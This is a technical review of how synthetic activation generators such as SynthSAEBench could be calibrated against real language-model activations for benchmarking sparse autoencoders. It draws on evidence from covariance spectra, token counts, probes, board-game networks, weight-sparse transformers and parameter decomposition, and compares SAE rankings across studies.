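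The median $p$ was 2.30 for directions found by contrasting texts, such as sentences about "he" and "she". It was 2.19 for the 33 most active latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, and about 2.0 for random directions and for differences between random sets of real activations. The result for contrasting texts held in six language models, but the researchers tested SAE latents in only one.

This is some evidence that decoder columns are better than random directions for building activations to insert into a model, but it does not show that the columns are accurate. In a small network with known features, true directions had a $p$ between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones still had a $p$ of 2.3 to 2.6. A decoder column that blends in part of another feature could therefore easily pass the test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report, from preliminary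 work, that some directions with a high $p$ do not otherwise behave like features.

### Five findings from SAEs on language models

Comparing SAEs does not require the generator to share the model's directions, so it suits benchmarks such as SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings from SAEs on language models that also appear in their synthetic data:

1. Matryoshka SAEs score well on the quality of their latents despite poor reconstruction.
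2. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score badly on quality.
3. SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than simple classifiers trained directly on activations.
4. Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well, and both count as state of the art.

On the synthetic data, the classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from the true labels and the researchers tuned a cut-off for each one, whereas an SAE latent counted as active whenever its output was above zero.

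Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that "performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to results on real LLM SAEs". The Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit results support this best. Better reconstruction did not come with better latents on either the benchmark or language models, though it easily could have. If a new SAE version does badly on the benchmark, a researcher has some reason to expect it to do badly on a language model too.

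The other three findings are weaker support, because many generators would probably produce them. A detector that fires more often usually catches more true cases and raises more false alarms, whatever the data. Classifiers trained with labels should beat an unsupervised SAE that has one latent for every four features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both keep only latents with large enough values, so their similar performance isn't surprising.

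SAE quality is also measured differently on the two kinds of data, by MCC and F1 against planted features on synthetic data and by SAEBench, a suite of indirect tests, on language models. Chanin found that SAEBench scores often disagree with one another. Across four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the rankings from different scores had an average correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 across very different SAEs. "Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench" is therefore a reasonable broad summary, but a poor target for matching a generator closely.

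The evidence is also partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use SAEBench results to argue that their synthetic data are realistic, and Chanin uses the same synthetic data to judge which SAEBench scores are valid. If the benchmark and the synthetic data are wrong in the same way, they will still agree. Chanin's audit does not depend entirely on the synthetic data, since he also measured how noisy the scores were on real models and how they changed during training.

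### Why agreement does not identify the settings

All five findings describe how SAEs behave, so some of the agreement may come from the SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can score similarly on trained and random networks.

Even if the agreement does come from the data, it cannot identify the right calibration unless other calibrations would disagree. For two generators A and B, Bayes' rule gives

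$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{findings})}{P(B \mid \text{findings})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{findings} \mid A)}{P(\text{findings} \mid B)}$$

If both generators reproduce all five findings, the last fraction is close to 1, and the findings give no reason to prefer either generator. This appears to be true of much of SynthSAEBench, where SAE versions generally kept the same ranking when the settings changed. That stability helps anyone who only wants to know which SAE version is better, but it also means that agreement with the findings is almost no evidence for a power-law exponent of 0.5, an L0 of 34 or any other particular value.

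The five findings were also known before the benchmark existed. Nothing suggests that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted their settings to reproduce them, but correctly predicting an unknown result would be better evidence. One such prediction follows from the benchmark. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlap between features, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while the other SAEs explained less. If the same mechanism operates in language models, Matching Pursuit's lead in reconstruction should be smaller in models with more dimensions, other things being equal.

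### Mismatches that would be informative

A mismatch narrows down the settings if the result varies between plausible generators and the researcher measures it the same way in synthetic and real activations. For example, two of the generators described earlier produce activations with the same average length, but one has 34 active features and the other has 136 weaker ones. The five findings might not distinguish them. But an SAE with 34 active latents could represent every active feature in the first and only a quarter of them in the second, so it should explain clearly less variance in the second. Training the same SAE on the real layer would show which generator comes closer, and repeating this at several values of L0 would give a curve to match.

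*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* gives a formula for dead latents, which no input can activate. The formula fitted synthetic data closely and ranked 454 combinations of real models and layers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82, but it slightly overestimated the number of dead latents in some layers. The researchers traced this to extreme values, which are more common in real activations than a bell curve allows and occasionally activate a latent that the formula counts as dead. The mismatch therefore points to a specific fault in the generator that a researcher could correct.

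The difference also has to be larger than the noise in the score. Chanin reran the SAEBench tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE. For a test that classifies text using five latents, a difference of 0.008 between two single runs was reliable. For a test that removes 50 latents and checks whether only the intended classifier gets worse, the difference had to be at least 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. A generator could be badly wrong without producing a detectable mismatch on that test.

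Some mismatches might persist at every setting, which would suggest that the generator has the wrong form. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building synthetic models on different assumptions about how networks represent features, then comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models. If a generator with curved or multi-dimensional features reproduced the real training curves and no generator that sums fixed directions could, that would be evidence against SynthSAEBench's current linear assumption.

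## Evidence about real activations that needs no sparse autoencoder

A mismatch between SAEs trained on real and synthetic activations shows that the generator is wrong, but it often doesn't show which setting to change. Researchers can measure some settings more directly, using a real model's activations, the text it reads, human labels, or networks whose structure is partly known. Each source covers only part of the generator, and several have their own biases.

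### Offsets and outliers

Two kinds of raw measurement have come up already. The average length of an activation constrains only a combination of L0 and magnitude, and activation plateaus test whole activations without isolating any one setting. The mean activation looks more useful, because it seems to give the generator's offset $b$. But part of the mean comes from the features themselves:

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = b + \sum_i p_i\,\bar{c}_i\,d_i$$

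Here $\bar{c}_i$ is a feature's average magnitude when it is active. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench-16k fires on 40% of samples with an average magnitude of 5, so it adds a component of length 2 to the mean, while the planted offset has a length of 0.5. A researcher who measured the mean of these activations and copied it into $b$ would count the feature's component twice.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the ratio of the mean activation's size to the variation around it is below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3. The researchers first applied LayerNorm to put every activation on a common scale, because differences in length between tokens' activation vectors would otherwise increase the variation and lower the ratio. Synthetic activations need the same rescaling before their ratio can be matched to these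 values.

These offsets come from dimensions that are large on every token. Language models also have massive activations, which appear on very few tokens. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a few coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical value at a single token position, and their values barely change between texts. They seem to help the model control its attention, and removing them can make the model perform worse.

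It is unclear how far massive activations depend on a model's design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The outlier reappeared in that channel on the first token, and grew when the researchers pushed the channel to be sparse. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters that avoided the usual outliers because its developers replaced Adam, the standard training algorithm. The training method evidently matters, so researchers should measure outliers in the model they are studying rather than copy them from another.

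Maximum activation values differ greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximums of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. If ordinary activations have a length of 100 and one token in 500 has a coordinate of 8,000, that token supplies about 93% of the average squared length. A generator fitted to this average would mostly fit the outlier, so it makes sense to leave the first token out or model it separately.

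### The covariance spectrum

The covariance matrix records how each pair of dimensions varies together. Its eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, are called the spectrum and give the variance along a series of perpendicular directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance in layers with huge outliers, while it took hundreds in models without them. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so if variance were spread evenly, explaining half of it would take about 2,000 directions. Variance therefore seems to be quite strongly concentrated even in layers without huge outliers.

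The eigenvalues of the activation covariance are enough to rule out some generators. In the equal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 random directions with equal variance lie in a 100-dimensional space. Random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between $(1-\sqrt{100/3200})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{100/3200})^2$ times their average, so the largest is only about twice the smallest. In a typical language model layer, the eigenvalues differ by much more than this.

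Researchers often describe the spectrum of real activations with a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$, where $\lambda_k$ is the $k$th largest eigenvalue. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses this form for activations inside feed-forward blocks and describes a sharp transition at an exponent of about 1.2, below which at least half the directions are needed to explain 80% of the variance. The power law itself gives a more gradual change. With 3,072 dimensions, explaining 80% of the variance takes 51% of the directions at an exponent of 0.7, 18% at 1.0, and 4% at 1.2. A generator should therefore match the measured curve, since a label such as "concentrated" can describe very different spectra.

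Matching the spectrum does not identify its cause. A steep spectrum could come from a few very common features, from features that fire together, or from feature directions concentrated in a small part of the space.

### Different features, same covariance

Write $\mathbf{D}$ for the matrix whose columns are the feature directions and $c$ for the list of magnitudes. The covariance of the activations is then

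$$\operatorname{Cov}(a) = \mathbf{D}\,\operatorname{Cov}(c)\,\mathbf{D}^\top$$

The left side is measurable. Both factors on the right are unknown, and many different pairs give the same product.

In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, if the features are independent with variance 1, the covariance is 1.5 times the identity matrix. Two independent features with variance 1.5 along any two perpendicular directions give the same matrix. The covariance therefore does not determine the number of features or their directions.

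Correlations are just as ambiguous. Two perpendicular features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 have the same covariance as two independent features along the diagonals between them, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5. A generator could therefore get the covariance right with either correlated features or uncorrelated features in the wrong directions.

More data would not help, because a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions contains only 295,296 distinct numbers, and specifying 16,384 directions in that space takes about 12.6 million, not counting their frequencies or magnitudes.

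Statistics beyond the covariance can separate some of these cases. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens with magnitude 1 has a variance of 0.09, and one that fires on 1% with magnitude 3 has almost the same variance. Their kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values, is about 8 for the first and 98 for the second, compared with 3 for a bell curve. But those figures are for each feature alone, and along a random direction dozens of active features mix together, which makes the distribution much closer to a bell curve. A researcher would need to know the feature's direction, at least roughly, to use kurtosis this way.

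### Tokens as features with known labels

The identity of the current token is a feature whose labels are certain, and a researcher can count how often each token occurs without running a model. The model also has a vector for every token in its embedding matrix, which converts tokens to vectors at the input, and usually another in the output layer, which scores candidates for the next token. If each token is a feature, a generator can take the feature frequencies from the text and the feature directions from the weights.

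*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examined the output vectors of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models. It treated tokens as the basic features and found that their frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. The average squared cosine similarity between output vectors was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

Random directions behave the same way, so this somewhat supports generators that use them. But as with decoder columns, an average over all pairs can hide close neighbours. In the same paper's toy networks, common features had nearly perpendicular directions and rare ones overlapped more. SynthSAEBench pushes its directions apart regardless of feature frequency, so if language models behave like the toy networks, the benchmark makes rare features too easy to distinguish.

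The output layer may also be unrepresentative of other layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that these measurements support one interpretation of the output layer and do not show what happens throughout the network. A middle layer has to represent topics, grammar and intermediate results as well as tokens.

The link between frequencies and the spectrum is more direct at the input. If every token had its own perpendicular vector of the same length, the variance along that vector would be nearly proportional to the token's frequency. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) proves a more general version under certain assumptions, in which the spectrum of the embeddings inherits the power law of the token counts. This suggests checking whether a layer's spectrum has the shape that token counts predict. If it does, the spectrum contains little evidence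 about other features.

Token vectors may also be mixtures of smaller parts. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) approximates token vectors in Qwen 2.5 as weighted sums of eight others. The vector for the Portuguese word "várias" becomes a combination of those for words such as "varias", "diversas" and "various", with a negative weight on "Brief". Similar words share directions, which independent random vectors would not reproduce. Odd components such as "Brief" suggest that the sums are convenient approximations rather than lists of true features.

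*VASAE* (2026) trains an SAE with one latent per vocabulary item, using the token embeddings as fixed reference directions. The latents can move, but the training objective pulls them towards the embeddings, so any similarity between the two is partly a result of the objective. A researcher who wants token directions would do better to use the embeddings themselves.

Token features can be very rare. If token frequencies follow an ideal power law with an exponent of 1 over 50,277 tokens, the vocabulary of one small model discussed below, the rarest token occurs about once in 570,000 positions, which is rarer than any feature Korznikov and colleagues planted. But each position holds exactly one token, so token features never fire together and their L0 is always 1. They provide no information about the dozens of other features that may be active at the same time.

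### Supervised directions

Human labels extend the same approach to concepts such as parts of speech, names or sentiment. The labels alone give a concept's frequency and its correlations with other labelled concepts. A researcher also needs the model's activations to find the concept's direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this without an SAE in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025). They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They labelled each sentence with the indirect object (Mary), the repeated name (John) and the order in which the names first appear. Each activation is then approximately a sum:

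$$a \approx \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

The vector for "the object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. When the researchers replaced activations in the relevant parts of the model with sums of such vectors, the model could still do the task. Subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the one for Mike usually had much the same effect as inserting the activation from a sentence with Mike in it.

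This is strong evidence that the directions are useful, but it does not show that they are the model's own features. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, a post about the work, claims only that the directions are highly compatible with the model's computation. The paper also describes an alternative SAE with one latent for every combination of two names and an order, about 100,000 in all. This SAE could represent each sentence with one active latent, while the supervised version uses three. Both would reconstruct the activations well, but a generator would get an L0 of 1 from the first and 3 from the second.

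The method also gives each vector a fixed coefficient, so it provides no distribution of magnitudes. A fixed coefficient is reasonable when a name is either present or absent. Makelov and colleagues say that their sentences are formulaic and that finding suitable labels for a new task takes a lot of work.

Averages have a further bias when concepts are correlated. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions and magnitude 1, each occurs on 10% of tokens, and they occur together on 5%. Sentences with A contain B half the time, so the average vector for A is

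$$(1 - 0.1)\,d_A + (0.5 - 0.1)\,d_B = 0.9\,d_A + 0.4\,d_B$$

The vector for B is the mirror image, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.74 although the true directions are perpendicular. Hedging causes the same distortion in an SAE. Fitting both vectors at once by regression removes the distortion, but only for concepts with labels. Templates avoid it because the researcher can choose the names independently.

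*From Isolation to Entanglement* tested how well supervised methods work when concepts are correlated. The researchers generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and passed them through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They repeated chosen sentences to correlate the concepts, for example so that positive sentiment occurred more often with science. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn one direction per concept. The probes' performance was steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and declined after that, but remained better than that of SAEs until about 0.9.

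Researchers can therefore use probes for moderately correlated concepts, but should train them on balanced examples before applying them to ordinary text. Even when a probe finds a good direction for one concept, changing activations along that direction may affect other concepts. The same study found that changing the best SAE latent for one concept often affected several others, despite good scores on separating the concepts.

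### Human categories and model features

Using labels for calibration assumes that the human concept matches something in the model. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for grammar in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, using 252,284 tokens, each with one of 17 part-of-speech tags. They could predict most tags accurately from the latents of an SAE on Llama-3-8B, and memorised word forms did not fully explain this accuracy. But no tag corresponded neatly to one latent; the tags depended on groups of latents, which differed in size and overlapped between related categories.

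This means that a researcher can't assume the model has a feature for nouns. It doesn't prove that the model lacks one, because an SAE may have split real grammatical features into pieces. The tags would also be an unusual set of features, because each occurs on 5.9% of tokens on average and every token has exactly one.

Another option is to train a dictionary with labels. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) trained one to reconstruct activations and predict grammatical labels at the same time, and the dictionary's units specialised in particular syntactic roles. The training also penalised activity, so the units' magnitudes and frequencies may have some of the same biases as an SAE's.

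### Magnitudes from probes

Projecting activations onto a supervised direction for a concept gives each token a score, the closest thing to a magnitude that labels can provide. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied these scores for text and images in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. Scores for tokens without the concept were roughly bell-shaped around zero, and scores for tokens with it mostly overlapped them, apart from a long upper tail. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of tokens with a concept in OpenSurfaces, a collection of labelled images, scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it.

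The researchers explain the tail with a model of attention. In this model, a component that detects a concept and writes the same concept back widens the gaps between tokens' scores, and the gaps between high scores grow fastest. With enough layers, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and even out the differences among them, but real models seem to have too few.

This evidence favours a generator whose magnitudes have a long tail over one with the narrow range in SynthSAEBench, where most features vary by less than a quarter of their average. It is weaker evidence about small magnitudes, because the label for joy covers a whole passage, including tokens that may have nothing to do with joy. A low score could therefore mean that the feature is weak or that it is absent. Interference from other features also spreads out the scores.

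The overlap makes probes very poor at counting rare concepts. Suppose a researcher uses the 98th percentile as a cut-off, which Goldberg and colleagues used only to measure separation. The probe then catches 40% of true cases and raises false alarms on 2% of other tokens. The measured frequency is

$$q = 0.4\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)$$

A concept that occurs on 1% of tokens would appear to occur on 2.4%, and one that occurs on 0.01% would appear to occur on 2.0%, which is 200 times too often. Knowing both error rates allows us to estimate the true frequency $p$ from the apparent frequency $q$, using $p = (q - 0.02)/(0.4 - 0.02)$. But for the rarer concept, an error of 0.004 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would be as large as the whole signal. A stricter cut-off would help but would miss more true cases.

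### Concept names and the width of an SAE

Counting names in text avoids this difficulty and works for much rarer concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, used such counts to examine what an SAE leaves out. The study involves SAEs, but the frequencies come from the text, so they provide an outside check on the SAEs' coverage.

The researchers trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase and took the five most active latents. They then generated descriptions of those latents, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers also counted how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training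 data. They preferred names with few other meanings, although "lead" still caused false matches.

The SAEs nearly always had a latent for common concepts but usually lacked one for rare concepts. In all three SAEs, the chance that a concept had a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Even this SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could name all of them.

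This is the clearest evidence that the rare end of an SAE's frequency curve is a property of the SAE. If the pattern extends to much smaller SAEs, one with 16,384 live latents would lack about half of the concepts that occur once in 16,000 tokens, and most rarer concepts.

The threshold also hints at the slope of the frequency curve. Suppose an SAE with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features, as in the simple model from Michaud and colleagues. The threshold is then the frequency of the $N$th feature, so a threshold proportional to $1/N$ implies that frequency is inversely proportional to rank, a slope of −1. The researchers themselves mention a possible link to Zipf's law. A slope of −1 is steeper than the slopes measured on Gemma Scope latents, and twice as steep as SynthSAEBench's.

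The inference is far from certain, because wider SAEs also split common features, so $N$ latents may cover fewer than $N$ features. The threshold could also depend on how many examples the SAE saw in training instead of how many latents it had, and all the concepts had one-word names. The slope is still more reliable than the absolute level, because a latent for a city also fires on descriptions of the city that never name it. If the $N$th feature fired on only one token in $N$, 12 million features would add up to an L0 of just 17.

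### Networks that play board games

In a board game, the process that generates the data is fully known. Researchers have trained networks to predict chess and Othello moves from the record of a game, which determines the exact board position at every point. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) chose a layer of such networks from which linear probes can accurately recover many properties of the board.

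Even complete knowledge of the game does not determine the number of features. Each of the 64 squares on an Othello board is empty or holds one player's disc or the other's. After 30 moves the board holds 34 discs, so 34 features are active if only discs count as features. If empty squares count too, 64 are always active. The network may also represent things that are not part of the position, such as which moves are legal.

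SAEs on Othello networks are far less sparse than those on language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that L0 in some layers of an Othello network came close to 128, the full number of dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for a 512-dimensional language model layer in earlier work. More features were active as the board filled up during the game. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) chose the best settings for each of eight SAE types on Othello, partly by how well they captured the board. The chosen SAEs had an average L0 of 219, more than three times the number of squares on the board.

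The 2024 Othello study attributes most of the density to the simplicity of the game, but also suggests that its SAEs may not have been very good. Either way, the frequencies of board features shouldn't be used in a generator for language. Board games are more useful for testing the measuring method, because researchers can calculate the true frequencies and correlations of the squares. This allows a round-trip test on activations from a real network, although the test depends on the chosen list of board features.

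### Transformers with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a language model whose parts are easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so training is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

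Two of the circuits worked out by hand provide evidence about activation magnitudes. One decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and it contains a unit that is positive after one kind of mark and negative after the other. The generator needs a signed component to reproduce this unit, as it does for a pair of opposite dense latents.

The other circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested. One unit detects opening brackets, and the model averages that unit's activation over all the preceding text. The magnitude of the average indicates the depth, but it also shrinks as the text gets longer. The researchers predicted that a long list would mislead the model, and it did. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, so graded magnitudes of this kind are probably not peculiar to sparse models. SynthSAEBench draws magnitudes at random around a mean,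 regardless of position or context.

Firing frequencies from these models are less informative. Training forced three quarters of the activations at each unit's location to be zero, so the average frequency of 25% was a chosen setting, like k in a TopK SAE. This constraint did not apply to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Kurtosis there rose as the weights became sparser, which suggests that sparse weights lead to sparse activations. Activations in an ordinary model with dense weights may therefore be less sparse than in these models.

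Many parts of weight-sparse transformers also remain hard to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rule held up reliably for 15% of non-zero weights in the sparse code model and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of the story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Most weights failed the test even in the sparse models, so these models' units are not a complete set of known features.

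Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. These bridges could eventually supply statistics for an ordinary model. But the researchers note that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Statistics from a bridge would therefore need the same checks as those from any other reference SAE.

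### Counting the parts of a model's weights

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for structure in the weights of a trained model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The model has 67 million parameters and the 50,277-token vocabulary mentioned above. The pieces are trained so that only a few are needed on any token, and the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output much.

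Of 38,912 available pieces, 9,972 were in use at the end of training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position, or 2.1%. The layers differed considerably:

| Layer | Pieces in use | Average needed per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The number of pieces in use did not grow with capacity, unlike the number of latents in an SAE. When the researchers varied the capacity from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count. Other methods that learn sparse units for the same model used nearly all their capacity. The researchers attribute the difference to the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, which stops the method from splitting one piece into many narrow versions.

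Calibration lacks a stable count of active features, and this count of active pieces, though stable, doesn't translate directly into one. Each piece of a weight matrix is a step in a computation, and several steps may read the same feature. The 205 active pieces also belong to 24 different matrices, whereas an SAE's L0 counts the features active at a single place in the model.

The number of active pieces also depends on training choices. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found that the method's sparsity penalty often left the pieces either too active or too sparse, and adjusted the penalty automatically to reach a target. The active pieces did not capture the whole computation. Keeping only the pieces the method marked as needed raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

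### What remains out of reach

The largest gap in this evidence concerns rare features. They are hard to detect in raw activations because they contribute so little to the variance. Labelled texts are too short to contain many examples of them. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear two or three times in the text that Bondielli and colleagues used. Probes for rare features produce false positives. Parameter decomposition discards pieces that are rarely needed. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a piece as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million or, in the capacity test, if it was active at least once per million tokens.

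Counts of tokens and names cover even very rare items, but a word's presence in the text does not show that the model has a feature for it, or how strongly that feature fires. Correlations between rare features are even harder to measure, for the same reasons they are hard to measure with an SAE. The total number of features and the true L0 of a language model also remain unknown, because every count depends on first deciding what to treat as one feature.

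The table lists what each source can contribute to a generator.

| Evidence | What researchers measure | What it can set | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Length and direction of the mean | Offset, after subtracting the features' share | Known frequencies, magnitudes and directions for common features |
| Massive activations | Extreme coordinates and their positions | A separate component for the first token | Measurements come from the same model |
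| Covariance spectrum | Variance along each direction | Nothing alone, but it rules out spectra that are too flat or too steep | Outliers do not dominate |
| Token counts | Frequency of each token | Frequencies of token features, including rare ones | Each token has its own feature |
| Embedding and output vectors | Directions and their overlap | Token directions and average crowding | Other layers resemble the input or output |
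| Labelled text | Frequency and co-occurrence of concepts | Frequencies and correlations of common concepts | Human concepts match model features |
| Supervised vectors and probes | Directions and scores | Directions, and the upper tail of magnitudes | Unlabelled concepts do not leak in |
| Concept names compared with SAE latents | Frequency at which latents go missing | Slope of the frequency curve, tentatively | SAEs learn common features first |
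| Board-game networks | Known board positions | No language settings, but they test the measuring method | The chosen board features are the network's own |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Activity of readable units | Signed and graded magnitudes | Ordinary models compute in similar ways |
| Parameter decomposition | Number of weight pieces in use | No setting directly; a count that is stable as capacity grows | Weight pieces correspond to features |

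## Whether conclusions change with the calibration, and how to report them

The independent evidence leaves so many settings open that several quite different generators could be considered realistic. Researchers can run the same comparison on each of them. If the same SAE version performs best every time, the unknown settings matter less, but if the best version changes, the result depends on a choice of settings that nobody can yet justify.

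### Equal frequencies and a long tail

The largest documented change comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who altered only the firing frequencies. Their setup was otherwise favorable to the SAEs, each of which had one latent per feature and the correct L0 of 20. They looked for latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a planted feature.

TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% on the equal-frequency data to 43% on the long-tailed data, while recovery for the other three versions rose from almost zero to 7–9%. Explained variance was of little use for detecting these differences in recovery. It was about 0.67 for the three versions that failed on the equal-frequency data, and about 0.71 for all four on the long-tailed data.

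Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its hard limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. They attribute the poor recovery of features in the long tail to the reconstruction objective, which rewards an SAE mainly for learning common features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

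The arithmetic is consistent with the second explanation. If an SAE recovered exactly the most common 8% of these features, it would cover about 55% of all firings. The most common 43% account for almost 99%. Both results therefore look worse when the recovery rate counts every feature equally than when it weights them by firings. The equal-count rate also depends heavily on how far the tail extends. TopK's 43% corresponds to learning every feature that fires more than about once in 1,100 samples. With the same cut-off, the alternative range described earlier, from $10^{-4.5}$ to $10^{-1.34}$, would give 54%.

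They also doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to language models. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, and the same was true of the other versions, so they call the synthetic advantage an artifact of the simplified data. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, by their own argument, these scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features, and so cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

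### Which SynthSAEBench results held

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed one setting of their benchmark at a time. In nearly every variant, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, as measured by MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction.

| Setting | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between directions | 1,536 down to 256 dimensions | Explained variance fell, except for Matching Pursuit, where it rose while MCC and F1 fell |
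| Strength of correlations | Scale of 0 to 0.25 | Explained variance mostly rose, F1 fell slightly, MCC was mixed |
| Rank of correlations | 1 to 100 | Almost none |
| Firing frequencies | All multiplied by the same factor | Same leaders |
| Spread of magnitudes | Standard deviation of 0.5 to 10 | MCC rose, F1 and explained variance fell, and L1 had the best MCC at the wide end |
| Depth of trees | Six levels, with two children per parent | Same leaders |

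They have no explanation for L1's success. A wide spread makes feature directions stand out more, which would raise every version's MCC, but it also produces many weak firings that look like interference.

Part of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the magnitudes drawn are negative, and the generator sets these to zero. The paper's definition still counts them as firings, although they add nothing to the activation. Even a perfect detector would miss them, which would limit its F1 to about 0.80. The widest spread is therefore a poor guide to realistic data, but L1's lead in MCC doesn't depend on this definition.

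The stable ranking is reassuring only for the settings they varied. Multiplying every frequency by the same number doesn't change the shape of the frequency curve, which mattered a great deal in Korznikov and colleagues' work. The SAEs also always had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Changing one setting at a time can't reveal effects that appear only when settings are combined, such as a steep frequency curve and a crowded space.

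### Two studies with different winners

The two studies seem to disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, which lead in one and fail in the other. They can't disagree about TopK, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include it in their comparison. Several differences in design could explain the conflict:

| Difference | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
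| SAE width | One latent per feature | One latent per four features | Not separately |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 | Partly: 256 to 1,536, with the same leaders |
| Correlations and trees | Neither | Both | Partly: strength, rank and depth, with mostly the same leaders |
| Frequency curve | Equal or log-uniform | Power law | Only the equal and log-uniform curves, where recovery changed greatly |
| Score | Nearest latent for every feature | One-to-one pairs, and F1 | Not separately |
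| Generator as a whole | Their own | SynthSAEBench | Yes, by running the first group's SAEs on the second group's data |

The test of overlap covers less overlap than the first study had. The average largest similarity would be about 0.25 with 16,384 features in 256 dimensions, compared with roughly 0.36 with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

The last row is the most informative. Korznikov and colleagues trained their four SAE versions on SynthSAEBench data and measured the mean largest cosine similarity between true and learned features:

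| SAE version | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

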